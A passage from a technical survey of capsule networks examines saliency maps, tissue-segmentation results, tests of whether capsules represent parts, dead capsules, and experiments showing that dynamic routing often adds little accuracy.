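If $S_j$ is the length of the parent's summed input before squashing and the coefficients are fixed, $g_i$ equals the contribution $c_{ij}\,(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$ from the previous section. The gradient and routing methods then give the same map for the last layer, unless the routing map leaves out the votes. The maps also differ if the gradient accounts for changes in the coefficients.

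Squashing causes trouble for every gradient method that passes back through it. For a vector of length $s$, the squashed length changes at the rate

$$\frac{2s}{(1+s^2)^2}.$$

A primary capsule's output length grows with its input length $s$ at a rate of 0.5 when $s = 1$ but only 0.06 when $s = 3$. A capsule that has detected its feature very strongly therefore reacts about eight times less to a further increase in length than one that has detected it moderately, so a saliency map may be dim on the clearest evidence in the image. The rate is zero when $s = 0$, so the gradient can't show that a missing part would have changed the answer.

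### Maps of tissue slides

*HistoSegCap* applied gradients to a capsule network for microscope slides. The network had to label every pixel with a tissue type, although its training labels only listed which types were present in each image. Such labels take much less work to produce than outlines, which a pathologist has to draw by hand. Most of the data came from the Atlas of Digital Pathology, which contains 17,670 images of stained tissue, each 272 pixels square.

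The researchers called the relevant part of their paper an interpretation of dynamic routing, and described their method as the first designed specifically for capsule networks. However, the maps don't use the routing coefficients. The method combines a gradient map with the decoder's drawings:

1. The network classifies the image and selects every tissue type whose class capsule is longer than a threshold.
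2. For each of these types, the decoder draws a separate picture from the class capsule's vector. Training pushes these pictures to add up to the original image, so each should contain the areas that belong to its own type.
3. SmoothGrad computes the gradient of each class capsule's length with respect to the pixels. The researchers average over 40 noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the noise.
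4. The method multiplies the drawing and the gradient map pixel by pixel, along with a mask that removes empty background. Each pixel then receives the label with the highest product.

Routing affects the result only because the gradient passes through it. This is a further demonstration that gradient methods work on capsule networks.

Mansoori and colleagues compared the maps with outlines that a pathologist had drawn on 43 images. They measured agreement by intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 when the regions do not overlap to 1 when they coincide. They averaged it separately over morphological types, which describe tissue structure, and functional types, such as glands.

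| Method | Morphological types | Functional types |
|---|---|---|
| HistoSegCap | 0.259 | 0.567 |
| SEAM | 0.254 | 0.505 |
| Histo-Puzzle | 0.222 | 0.562 |
| HistoSegNet | 0.221 | 0.551 |
| SEC | 0.163 | 0.323 |
| DSRG | 0.138 | 0.473 |
| MPS-PDA | 0.094 | 0.306 |

For two regions of equal size, a score of 0.567 means they share about 72% of their area, and a score of 0.259 means about 41%. HistoSegCap scored highest in both columns, but beat the next-best method by only 0.005 in each. Mansoori and colleagues had also used the same 43 images to choose the number of copies and the amount of noise for SmoothGrad. Choosing settings on the same images used for scoring tends to inflate the scores slightly, which could account for such a narrow lead.

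The researchers also tested the network, without retraining, on 165 images of colon glands from another collection. The overlap was 0.535 for healthy glands and fell steadily as the cancer became more severe, reaching 0.307 for the most abnormal tissue. They suggest that this decline could indicate how diseased the tissue is. These images are a fairer test because the researchers had not tuned the method on them, but they did not run the other methods on these images for comparison.

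High overlap makes a map useful for labelling tissue, but it doesn't establish that the map is faithful. If the network recognised glands by the tissue around them, an unfaithful map could score well against the pathologist's outline by highlighting the glands, while a faithful map would highlight the surrounding tissue and score badly.

The multiplication in step 4 makes this problem worse. Where the gradient is strong but the decoder has drawn nothing, the product is close to zero, so the evidence disappears from the map. If the brain-scan maps had been made this way, with a decoder that drew mainly the tumour, the skull outline might not have appeared. Someone looking for shortcuts should examine the gradient map before the method combines it with anything else.

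### Which tests have researchers run on these maps?

A masking test checks a map of an image by covering the regions that are brightest on the map with grey patches and measuring how much the class capsule's vector shortens. It then does the same with random regions of equal size, because any grey patch creates new edges, and the network may react to those edges instead of the missing evidence. A randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

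| Map | How researchers judged it | Masking or randomisation test |
|---|---|---|
| Routing path, light echoes | By eye, and by a brightness threshold against image labels | None |
| Routing path, brain scans | By eye, beside the known tumour locations | None reported by Safdari |
| Coefficient times capsule length | By eye | None |
| HistoSegCap | Overlap with a pathologist's outlines | None |

The masking test by Bondarenko and colleagues removed capsules instead of covering parts of the image, so it doesn't validate any of these maps.

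A map made only from coefficients should pass the randomisation test easily, because the coefficients stay close to equal in an untrained network, which should make the map nearly flat. A map that multiplies the coefficients by capsule length might not pass so easily. Convolutions with random weights still respond more strongly to edges than to a blank wall, so a map of capsule length might show the outline of a cat even though the network had never learned what a cat is. An observer judging by eye could mistake that outline for evidence that the network was using the right part of the picture.

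## Do capsules represent parts, and does routing join them into objects?

The parse tree in the 2017 design depends on two claims: that a capsule represents the same part in every image, and that its routing coefficients link this part to the object it belongs to. A visualization with a bright patch over a cat's ear is not enough to show that the capsule detects ears. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no labels for parts, so most researchers have tested the claims indirectly, by working out how a network with a real hierarchy of parts should behave and checking whether trained networks behave that way.

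### How much does the tree change between images?

Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 architectures with one to eight routing steps, 81 for affNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10. The affNIST networks learned from MNIST digits placed at random positions on a larger background, and training stopped once they reached 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits. The researchers then ran them on affNIST's distorted digits.

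If routing builds a separate tree for each image, a capsule should send its output to different parents on different images. The researchers therefore recorded each capsule's coefficients over all the test images and took their standard deviation. They compared it with "perfect" routing, in which a capsule gives its whole budget to one parent at a time and chooses each of the $n$ parents equally often. Each coefficient is then 1 on a fraction $1/n$ of the images and 0 on the rest, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-1/n)/n}$. The score of capsule $i$ is the average ratio

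$$D_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{std}(c_{ij})}{\sqrt{(1-1/n)/n}}.$$

It is 0 if the coefficients never change and 1 if routing is perfect. Multiplying it by $n$ gives what Mitterreiter and colleagues call the expected number of targets.

The main example has four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten class capsules. The table gives averages over ten trained copies. A capsule is dead if its length stays close to zero on every image. The figures for targets match a count of live parents only.

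| Layer | Live capsules | Active on an average image | Live parents above | Score $D$ | Effective targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary) | 16.0 of 16 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 3.78 |
| 5 (class) | 10.0 of 10 | 3.1 | – | – | – |

Mitterreiter and colleagues describe the routing from layers 2 and 3 as almost static, and conclude that the trees cannot describe varied images. They attribute the more varied routing from layer 4 to the class labels, which act directly on the layer above it. Their other affNIST networks gave similar results, although the primary capsules of the best network with three routing steps had 10.18 effective targets out of 25. On CIFAR-10 the routing changed even less. The best network with a single routing step had 128 primary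 capsules and 0.62 effective targets out of ten.

### What does static routing rule out?

The number of effective targets is not a literal count, since a capsule that always chooses the same parent scores 0, not 1, and one that alternates evenly between two of seven parents scores 2.86. The score also can't distinguish nearly fixed routing from routing that keeps changing but only weakly favours any parent. With seven live parents, as in layer 2, a capsule scores about 0.25 if it sends everything to its usual parent on 90% of images and everything to one other parent on the remaining 10%. It gets the same score if it favours each of the seven parents equally often but gives the favourite only 0.36 and each of the others 0.11. The average coefficients would distinguish the two cases, since they would be 0.9 for one parent in the first and 0.14 for every parent in the second.

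A network could have a hierarchy of parts even if its routing were truly fixed. Suppose a network learns to recognise faces and cars. Its nose capsule should always route to the face and its wheel capsule to the car, so both would score 0. The trees would still differ between images, because the nose capsule would be inactive in a picture of a car. Only a part that belongs to several kinds of object needs to change its parent. Handwritten digits do share parts, such as the upright stroke of a 1, a 4 and a 9, so a digit network with a real hierarchy should contain some capsules that switch. But the average score could still be low if only a few capsules switched and the rest were specialised.

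This defence requires capsules to switch off when their part is missing, but all 16 primary capsules were active on every image, with an average length of 0.95. If the same capsules are always active and always route the same way, every image has the same tree. The CIFAR-10 network with one routing step comes close to this. All 128 of its primary capsules were active on every photograph, and their coefficients barely changed between images, even those of different classes. It still classified 78% of the images correctly, so the information that separated the classes must have been in the poses and the votes, not in the shape of the tree.

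The case against a hierarchy is weaker in the higher layers of the affNIST network. On an average image, about 75% of the live capsules in layer 2 were active, 80% in layer 3 and 59% in layer 4. The capsules were therefore somewhat selective, but the researchers did not check whether their activity matched parts of digits, such as loops or strokes.

Mitterreiter and colleagues also argue that a layer with fewer active capsules than classes cannot carry separate information for each class. That would be true if each capsule served only one class, but parts are useful because objects can share them. Six capsules that are each on or off can form 64 combinations, even before counting the information in their poses. Having only six live capsules limits what layer 4 can represent, but those capsules could still represent parts.

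### How far the results apply to the 2017 network

The networks in these experiments use a different squashing function from the 2017 design, to keep signals from shrinking toward zero over many layers. It gives a vector with input length $s$ an output length of $1-e^{-s}$, so an input of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.095, where the original function would reduce it to 0.01. The networks also run ten routing passes instead of three.

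The convolutional front end matters more. It has five layers, and each primary capsule receives information from the whole image. In the 2017 network, by contrast, each of the 1,152 primary capsules covers only a patch of 17 by 17 pixels. Many cover only blank background, so we can't assume that all of them are active on every image.

The 2017 network also has no middle layer that could hold loops or strokes. Renzulli and colleagues counted 8,147 trees, which shows that its routing varies from image to image. But changing a single coefficient is enough to make a new tree, so a network can have thousands of trees with a low score for each capsule.

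### Why capsules die and stay dead

Of the networks that Mitterreiter and colleagues described in detail, every one with more than one routing step had dead capsules. The table shows the best network at each depth and the highest share of dead capsules in any of its layers.

| Routing steps | affNIST accuracy | Dead in worst layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Dead in worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
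| 2 | 88% | 75% | 79% | 47% |
| 3 | 86% | 72% | 77% | 72% |
| 4 | 85% | 56% | 69% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 91% | 49% | 84% |
| 6 | 83% | 69% | 43% | 84% |

The researchers explain the deaths through the gradients that training uses to adjust the network. For a class capsule $k$, the gradient of the margin loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{v}_k} = \Big(-T_k\max(0,\,m^+-\lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert)+\lambda(1-T_k)\max(0,\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert-m^-)\Big)\frac{2\,\mathbf{v}_k}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert}.$$

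The last factor always has length 2. If the digit is present and its capsule has shrunk to a length of 0.01, the gradient has a size of 2 × (0.9 − 0.01) = 1.78. A gradient this large strongly pushes the capsule to grow, so class capsules recover after shrinking.

A capsule in a middle layer has no label of its own. It influences the loss only through its votes, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}=\mathbf{W}_{ij}\mathbf{u}_i$, so the gradients are

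$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_i}=\sum_j \mathbf{W}_{ij}^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{W}_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}}\,\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}.$$

The gradient on the capsule's output is proportional to its outgoing matrices, and the gradient on those matrices is proportional to the capsule's output. If the output and the matrices are both close to zero, neither can grow. The matrices leading into the capsule also stop changing, because their gradients pass back through it. Mitterreiter and colleagues tracked one network throughout training and found that once a capsule's length reached zero, it stayed at zero.

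The equations explain why a dead capsule doesn't recover, but not why it dies. A short capsule with large outgoing matrices still receives a correction and could recover. The original squashing function makes recovery harder because its derivative is zero at length zero, which blocks corrections to a capsule at exactly that length, however large its outgoing matrices are.

Other routing methods have the same problem. *Vanishing Activations* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2023) tested EM routing and two later methods, variational Bayes routing and self-routing, on five image datasets, adding between one and ten capsule layers to each network. Variational Bayes routing fits clusters to the votes much as EM routing does, while self-routing computes the coefficients directly from each capsule's pose, without using agreement. Deeper networks had more dead capsules and lower accuracy, though self-routing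 was affected least.

A network with EM routing and ten added layers was trained to distinguish ten breeds of dog. Many capsules were highly active after the first round of training, but after fifty rounds all of them were dead, and accuracy was 11.9%, close to chance. With three added layers on MNIST, the capsules stayed alive and accuracy reached 98.7%.

Everett and colleagues count a capsule as dead if its average activation over all images and positions is 0.01 or less. This definition could include a good part detector. For example, a capsule type that responds fully to one kind of part, which appears in a tenth of the images and at one of 64 positions, would count as dead because its average activation is 1/640, or about 0.0016. Mitterreiter and colleagues avoid this mistake by also requiring the activation to vary very little. The problem doesn't affect the collapse of the ten-layer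 network, where accuracy fell along with the activations.

Capsules can also die without reducing accuracy. *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning* (2024) describes a network with six intermediate layers in which the share of dead capsules kept growing during training while accuracy stayed at about 76%. With a seventh layer, every intermediate capsule was dead and accuracy was 10%. Dead capsules are a sign that the upper part of the tree is much smaller than in its diagram, but a network that still works may be using the remaining capsules in many different ways.

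### Do capsules recognise a part after it moves?

When a part moves or tilts, the length of its capsule's vector should stay the same. To test this, Mitterreiter and colleagues ran $k$ images through a network, then transformed the same images and ran them again. For each capsule they collected the two lists of lengths, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and computed

$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert},$$

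which is 1 if the lengths do not change. The average fell steadily as they rotated, sheared, rescaled or shifted the digits by larger amounts, and it fell in every layer below the class capsules. Networks with one and with eight routing steps gave similar results.

The measure probably understates the change, because lengths are never negative. Two unrelated lists of lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 would still score about 0.75.

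The shift is the most informative transformation because training placed the digits at random positions and each primary capsule received input from the whole image. A capsule for the loop of a 6 therefore had ample opportunity to learn to detect the loop anywhere. Rotation is less informative because training included no artificially rotated digits, so it might have caused errors even in a network with good part detectors.

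Mitterreiter and colleagues repeated the test on the primary capsules of the original 2017 network, where the values also fell. This result is weaker evidence because the 2017 design records the position of a small part partly by which capsule responds. When a digit moves several pixels, one capsule's vector should become shorter and another's longer. A fairer test of that network would follow each part to its new position and compare the capsules of the same type there. Rotating a digit causes a similar problem because it also moves the outer strokes.

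### Faces with the parts in the wrong places

An experiment with rearranged faces gives the best evidence that routing can respond to how parts fit together. Venkataraman, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning*, trained networks to distinguish faces from pictures of animals. They then tested the Picasso problem from the first section by swapping the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth in the test faces and measuring how far the activation for "face" dropped.

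The experiments used several trained versions of each of two capsule architectures. In one version, all routing coefficients stayed equal, so agreement had no effect. Others added a penalty on the entropy of each capsule's coefficients, to push the capsule towards sending its output to a single parent.

| Network | Ordinary faces | Swapped parts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with pooling | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0% |
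| Convolutional, ResNet type | 0.632 | 0.592 | 6% |
| Capsule A, equal coefficients | 0.727 | 0.714 | 2% |
| Capsule A, dynamic routing | 0.730 | 0.646 | 12% |
| Capsule A, entropy penalty | 0.727 | 0.546 | 25% |
| Capsule B, equal coefficients | 0.729 | 0.719 | 1% |
| Capsule B, dynamic routing | 0.730 | 0.679 | 7% |
| Capsule B, strongest effect of the penalty | 0.714 | 0.391 | 45% |

The comparison within each architecture is useful because the networks differ only in how they route and all receive the same altered pictures. The task did not require sensitivity to the arrangement, since skin alone could have distinguished a face from an animal. Even so, the activation fell further with routing than with equal coefficients, and further still when routing had to assign each capsule to one parent.

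The effect of ordinary dynamic routing is modest, though. The drop was 7% for Architecture B and 6% for the ResNet. The version with the 45% drop also classified ordinary test images less accurately, at 96.6% compared with almost 100% for the version without the penalty. Swapping parts also leaves visible seams and stretched features, which might disturb votes that depend on agreement more than they disturb a simple average. Cutting out each part, resizing it slightly and putting it back where it was would test this. If the activation dropped just as far, the network would be reacting to the editing and not to the arrangement.

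A drop in the activation for "face" also doesn't show that capsules represent the parts, because the network could detect that the picture no longer fits together without having a capsule for the nose.

### Do the maps of parts lie inside the maps of objects?

Tawalbeh and Oramas looked for parts more directly, by comparing saliency maps of primary capsules with those of class capsules. They selected the 200 primary capsules with the highest coefficients for the predicted class. For each one, they passed only that capsule's output through the rest of the network and made a saliency map of the resulting prediction. They made a similar map for the class capsule and turned it into a region by keeping only the pixels above a threshold.

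If a capsule represents part of an object, its map should lie mostly inside the object's region. The measure, called relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the capsule's map that does. With $h_p$ for the value of the map at pixel $p$ and $M$ for the region,

$$A=\frac{\sum_{p\in M}h_p}{\sum_{p}h_p}.$$

The researchers also merged all 200 maps into one, taking the highest value at each pixel, in case several small parts together covered the object. The table gives the average scores at a threshold of 0.25.

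| Routing and maps | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, single capsules | 12% | 26% | 18% | 33% |
| Dynamic, merged | 12% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| EM, single capsules | 8% | 19% | 19% | 13% |
| EM, merged | 7% | 14% | 14% | 10% |

Tawalbeh and Oramas take these low scores as a sign that capsule networks may not encode part-whole relationships effectively. They add that the maps were sparse, with isolated bright pixels, and that this kind of measure favours smooth maps. Two sparse maps can trace the same stroke without overlapping if they are a pixel apart. The computation required also kept them from examining more than 200 capsules.

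The scores are hard to interpret without knowing the chance level. A map with its bright pixels in random places would score, on average, the share of the image that the region covers. For the 784-pixel MNIST images in this test, a score of 12% is twice the chance level if the region covers 47 pixels, but no better than chance if it covers 94. The paper doesn't give the regions' sizes. Region size also explains part of the scores' strong dependence on the threshold. As the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the region shrinks, and the MNIST score for single capsules under dynamic routing falls from 31% to 3%. Dividing each score by the region's share of the image would make the scores comparable.

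A comparison with an ordinary convolutional network is also missing. Its gradient maps would probably follow the strokes of a digit too, since the rest of the image is blank. If its detectors scored as well as the capsules, the overlap would be due to the images rather than the capsule design.

A high score wouldn't be strong evidence that a capsule represents a part either, because a capsule that responded to the whole digit would also score close to 100%. Merging the maps does not help, because the measure ignores how much of the object they cover. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the merged maps covered large areas of the objects, but their scores fell because more of the map lay outside the small region.

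A more direct test would be to compare each capsule's map with the labelled eyes, noses and mouths in CelebA photographs. This would show whether any capsule consistently picks out one of these parts. Tawalbeh and Oramas used 2,842 test photographs with these labels, but they scored the network's maps only against one another.

### Capsules that similar digits share

Some of the same researchers' findings fit better with the idea that capsules represent parts. Their lists of the ten most important primary capsules for each class partly overlap. On MNIST, the lists for 1 and 7 share four capsules, those for 3 and 5 share three, and those for 0 and 9 share only one. A 1 and a 7 both have a long downward stroke, so a capsule for that stroke should appear on both lists.

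An overlap of four out of ten is far more than chance if the lists come from all 1,152 primary capsules, since two random lists would share 0.09 capsules on average. If the lists come from the 32 capsule types, two random lists would share about three. The overlap test ranks 200 units in the same layer, which suggests that the lists come from the larger pool.

Because a capsule's coefficients must sum to 1, a shared capsule can rank highly for both digits only if it gives a large share to the digit capsule for 1 when the image shows a 1, and to the digit capsule for 7 when it shows a 7. Dynamic routing should do this with a stroke that both digits share. The capsules that appeared on only one list are specialists, and we would expect their routing to be static.

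The shared capsules were much less active than the exclusive ones, so their votes are likely to be short and may contribute little to either digit despite their high coefficients. The pattern was also less clear elsewhere. On SVHN, 0 and 2 shared six capsules, but the link between shared capsules and the look of the digits was weaker, perhaps because neighbouring digits appear in the same photograph. With EM routing on MNIST, 5 and 7 shared three capsules, but 4 and 5 shared just one. We would expect sharing if capsules represent parts, but we would also expect it from most networks that work, since an ordinary network reuses a stroke detector for every digit that contains the stroke.

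### Information in the middle layer

Lin, Li and Ma (2018), in *On Learning and Learned Representation with Dynamic Routing in Capsule Networks*, compared the middle layers of a capsule network and a similar convolutional network, both trained to identify two overlapping digits. Each of their test sets had 81 images, with one digit fixed and the other shifted by up to four pixels in each direction. Only the horizontal and vertical shifts vary within a set, so a good representation should arrange the images in a pattern like a 9 by 9 grid.

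To check this, they reduced each middle layer's output to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, and measured how far the points lay from a regular grid. The average distance was 0.313 for the capsule network and 0.394 for the convolutional one. The difference between these averages is smaller than either network's standard deviation (0.10 and 0.16, from variances of 0.010 and 0.025).

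Lin and colleagues used the Chamfer distance, which matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set and ignores which image the point came from, so a perfect grid would get a perfect score even if the images were in scrambled order. They also drew lines between images with the same shift, and the capsule network's arrangement looked more orderly. This is some evidence that its middle layer encodes position. It doesn't show that individual capsules represent parts, because the information could be spread across all of them.

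Their other experiment comes closer to testing for reusable parts. They split the pairs of digits into two groups so that each pair, such as 7 and 8, occurred in only one group but every digit occurred in both. They trained networks on one group, froze the lower layers, and retrained the upper layers on the other. The capsule network lost only a little accuracy, while the convolutional network lost a lot. But the convolutional network did badly even when both rounds of training used the same group, so its loss came largely from attaching new upper layers to old lower ones. The reusable parts could also be whole digits rather than strokes, since each image is made of two digits.

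Lin and colleagues also measured the entropy of each capsule's coefficients and found that it fell during training. This is compatible with the rise in entropy that Renzulli and colleagues reported, because Lin and colleagues measured how evenly one capsule's coefficients are spread across parents on one image, whereas Renzulli and colleagues measured how many different trees occur across images. As training proceeds, each capsule's coefficients can become more concentrated on one parent while the combinations of parents across capsules become more varied. A parse tree needs this concentration, but the growing variety of trees makes them hard for a person to read.

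### Testing capsules on images with known parts

The most direct recent test, *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025), uses artificial images whose parts are known exactly. Lines form characters, and characters form words. The dataset records each line's endpoints, thickness and brightness, and each character's type and eight pose values, including position, size and rotation. These labels separate two tasks that a capsule network has to perform, finding the parts in the image and inferring the wholes from them.

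The first task was the ordinary one of naming a single character in an image, with training sets of 100 to 60,000 pictures. The 2017 capsule network needed many more examples than a small modern convolutional network to reach the same accuracy.

To find out which step was failing, they trained a separate convolutional network to predict the lines in each image, which it did fairly accurately. They then trained new capsule and convolutional networks on the activations of its last hidden layer instead of the images. These activations contain information about the lines, but the network that produced them was never trained on the names of the characters. Both new networks learned from far fewer examples than before, and they performed almost equally well.

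Levi and van der Wilk conclude that the capsule network's bottleneck is finding the parts. Mitterreiter and colleagues similarly suspect that the convolutional front end produces poor primary capsules. The conclusion also fits the design of the 2017 network, which uses two plain convolutions to find the parts. An outdated front end could explain the gap in the first experiment, since the competing network had several newer features that help with training.

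Even with good information about the parts, the capsule network was no better than a convolutional network at working out the whole. However, each image in this comparison contained only one character, so the network did not have to decide which part belonged to which object. Routing should help most when an image contains several objects and the same part could belong to more than one of them.

The dataset includes such a task, with the lines of up to three characters in random order, but Levi and van der Wilk did not run the capsule network on it. A SetTransformer, which uses attention to compare every item in a set with every other, performed best. With two or more layers, it had less than a tenth of the error of any other network they tried. So networks can learn to group lines into characters without capsule routing, and nobody has yet shown how well a capsule network would do on the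 same task. The study also did not check whether individual capsules matched individual lines, although the dataset's records would make that possible.

Some recent work on part-whole hierarchies drops routing. *Modern GLOM* (2026) rejects the use of one vector for a whole, such as a face, that receives votes from all its parts, and instead gives each part its own copy of the whole's vector. The lip predicts one face vector and the ear predicts another, and a standard clustering method then groups the parts whose predictions are similar. A reader would find the part-whole tree in these clusters without having to interpret routing coefficients. But the method assumes that the network has already formed vectors for parts and wholes, which the 2017 design failed to do efficiently on Levi and van der Wilk's images.

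## Does the network need dynamic routing at all?

Any explanation based on the routing coefficients assumes that they affect the answer. One way to check is to fix every coefficient at the same value, such as 0.1 when there are ten digit capsules. If the network performs equally well, an explanation of which capsules were routed to which digit may describe a step that doesn't affect the answer.

The worked example from the first section shows how that could happen. With equal coefficients, J had a length of 0.556 and K had 0.200. Two more passes widened the gap but did not change which was longer.

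Routing can also reverse a result. Suppose capsules A and B cast votes that are single numbers. Both vote 0.5 for J, but for K, A votes 2 and B votes −1.2.

| Pass | A's share to K | B's share to K | Length of J | Length of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.434 | 0.207 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.341 | 0.207 | 0.427 |

The votes for K mostly cancel at first, so J leads. But A's vote for K is longer than B's, so K's output has the same sign as A's vote. Routing then gives A more weight at K and B less, and K overtakes J on the second pass. Only experiments can show how often this happens in trained networks.

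### Equal and random coefficients

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared five routing algorithms with two substitutes. Uniform routing gives every link the same strength, and random routing draws each strength between 0.8 and 1.2. They placed a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network, and trained each version three times. For the rotation test, they trained on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested on digits rotated by up to 180.

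| Routing algorithm | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, three passes | Rotated MNIST, uniform | Rotated MNIST, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 90.9% | 88.4% | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| EM routing | 93.0% | 92.6% | 60.4% | 52.3% |
| Optimisation-based | 93.4% | 93.2% | 61.6% | 59.8% |
| Group-equivariant | 91.4% | 91.5% | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| Attention-based | 93.2% | 70.3% | 60.4% | 57.9% |

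Only the group-equivariant algorithm beat uniform routing on CIFAR-10, and its lead was much smaller than the variation between training runs. Random routing did about as well as uniform routing, but this adds little evidence, because the differences between strengths so close to 1 nearly average out over many capsules.

The experiment's design gave routing little chance to help. ResNet-34 can classify these images well by itself, and for dynamic routing the researchers averaged ResNet-34's features over the whole image before forming capsules. This averaging removes the positions that routing was supposed to use to check whether parts agree. The researchers also tried a two-layer front end and stacks of two to five capsule layers, and saw no improvement.

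More passes generally made accuracy worse. With dynamic routing, it fell to 86.5% on CIFAR-10 after ten passes. Paik and colleagues blame polarisation, in which most coefficients fall to 0 and a few rise to 1. If $a_{ij}$ is the agreement between a vote and its parent's output, each pass changes the coefficient to

$$c_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \frac{c_{ij}\,e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k c_{ik}\,e^{a_{ik}}}.$$

A capsule's coupling coefficients stop changing only when one parent has all the weight, or when every parent that still has some weight agrees with the capsule to exactly the same degree. The second case is very unlikely, so the routing loop keeps pushing each capsule towards a single parent. A parse tree with clean branches may therefore only show that the loop ran for longer.

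Paik and colleagues called for a routing algorithm with a mathematical foundation that would let it converge without losing uncertainty. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) partly meets this need. It proves that the 2017 procedure converges and identifies a concave function that the procedure minimises under linear constraints. But a concave function has its minimum at a corner of the allowed region. If the constraints are that each capsule's coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, the corners are the states in which every capsule has exactly one parent, so the proof is consistent with polarisation and does not prevent it.

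### Can the matrices replace the coefficients?

In *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, Gu and Tresp (2019) removed routing from the 2017 design by fixing every coefficient at one divided by the number of classes. They trained each version with five random seeds.

| Dataset | Dynamic routing | No routing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.41% | 99.54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.12% | 92.53% |
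| SVHN | 91.32% | 92.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.64% | 76.28% |

Their explanation is that the learned matrices absorb the coefficients. A parent's summed input is

$$\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i = \sum_i \mathbf{W}'_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i, \qquad \mathbf{W}'_{ij} = c_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}_{ij},$$

so a network could learn $\mathbf{W}'_{ij}$ directly and do without $c_{ij}$.

Training can absorb a routing coefficient into the matrices exactly only if the coefficient is the same for every image. If a capsule for a downward stroke assigns a coefficient of 0.9 to the digit 1 on some images and 0.9 to the digit 7 on others, no single set of matrices can reproduce both. The accuracies show that these tasks don't require the part of routing that varies between images.

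Gu and Tresp also kept routing but treated its coefficients as constants when computing the gradients for training. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points on any of the four datasets, so training hardly depends on gradients through the coefficients.

The 2017 network was known for coping with distorted digits, so that test was repeated without routing. A network without routing, trained on shifted digits, classified 81.8% of affNIST's distorted digits correctly. This was compared with the 79% that Sabour and colleagues had published for the 2017 network, rather than with a network trained for the comparison. A later retraining of the 2017 design gave almost the same result, 79.1%.

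Gu and Tresp found a larger improvement from sharing one set of matrices among all primary capsules, which raised accuracy to 93.2% without routing. In the 2017 design, each primary capsule has its own matrices, which are trained only on strokes that appear at that capsule's position. If a distortion moves a stroke to an unfamiliar place, the matrices there may never have been trained on it.

### What made capsule networks robust?

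In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) identified five differences between a capsule network and an ordinary convolutional network, and changed them one at a time: the separate matrices, dynamic routing, squashing, the margin loss and the decoder that receives only the correct class's vector. The table shows accuracy on affNIST for networks that all scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits.

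| Network | Parameters | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 2017 comparison network | 35.4 million | 66.0% |
| Capsule, dynamic routing | 13.5 million | 79.0% |
| Capsule, no routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Capsule, shared matrices and dynamic routing | 7.5 million | 89.0% |
| Capsule, shared matrices, no routing | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

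The last network averages each feature map over the whole image before classifying. The 2017 convolutional network lacked this step, so it was a weak baseline. It also used filters of 5 by 5 pixels, while the capsule network used 9 by 9. When Gu and colleagues gave the capsule network 5 by 5 filters, its accuracy fell to 70.3%, much closer to the convolutional network's 66.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary digits also fell, to 98.2%.

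Global averaging discards position, so its success here makes affNIST a poor test of whether a network represents pose.

Other networks give similar results on distorted images. Mitterreiter and colleagues compared both kinds of routing in 21 networks of different sizes, and uniform routing did better on affNIST in every case, by 3 to 8 points. *RobCaps* (2023) tested DeepCaps, the deeper design from 2019, and found minimal differences. DeepCaps classified 79.9% of distorted CIFAR-10 photographs correctly without dynamic routing and 78.7% with it.

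### Tasks where routing helped

Results conflict on overlapping digits, where routing should help more. Gu and Tresp reported 95.5% without routing and 95% with it. In the 2021 study, the capsule network reached 93.3% with routing and 90.1% without, averaged over five runs that varied by about 0.3 points.

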